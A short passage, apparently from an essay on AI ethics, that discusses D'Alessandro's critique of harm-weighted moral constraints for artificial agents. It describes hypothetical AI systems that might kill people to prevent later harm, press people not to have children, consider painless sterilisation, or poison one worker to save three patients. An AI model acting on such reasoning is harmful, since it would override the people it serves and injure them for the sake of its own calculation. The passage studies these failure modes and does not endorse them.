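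This conclusion depends on treating the constraint as a quantity to minimise over time. A rule against doing harm now would not let the system kill people to avoid doing more harm later, just as the poisoner with the teapot may not drive over someone to reach the people she has endangered. D'Alessandro notes that a system with the stricter rule might still try to persuade people to stop having children, or consider sterilising them painlessly. Unruh's principle may not rule this reasoning out, since it's unclear whether bringing someone into existence increases that person's risk of harm.

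D'Alessandro also considers reducing the extra weight on doing harm, perhaps so that a harm counts only twice as much as an equal benefit. Creating people would then be permissible if their lives contained at least twice as much good as bad. But he warns that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the view resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. With a weight of two, the building agent would be permitted to poison one worker to save three patients.
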